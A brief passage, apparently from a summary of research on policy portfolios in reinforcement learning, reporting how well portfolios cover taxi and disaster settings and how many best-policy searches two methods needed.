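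The taxi results are less regular because learning algorithms do not reliably find the best policy. A portfolio of eight policies, computed with α = 0.9, reached only 0.87. In all three settings, "best" means the best in a finite set of policies that the researchers had trained.

Finding the portfolio can require many searches for a best policy. For four policies in the disaster setting, the method needed 43 searches. Another version repeatedly tries the midpoint of the range of exponents that looks worst covered. It needed only four searches and reached 0.921.
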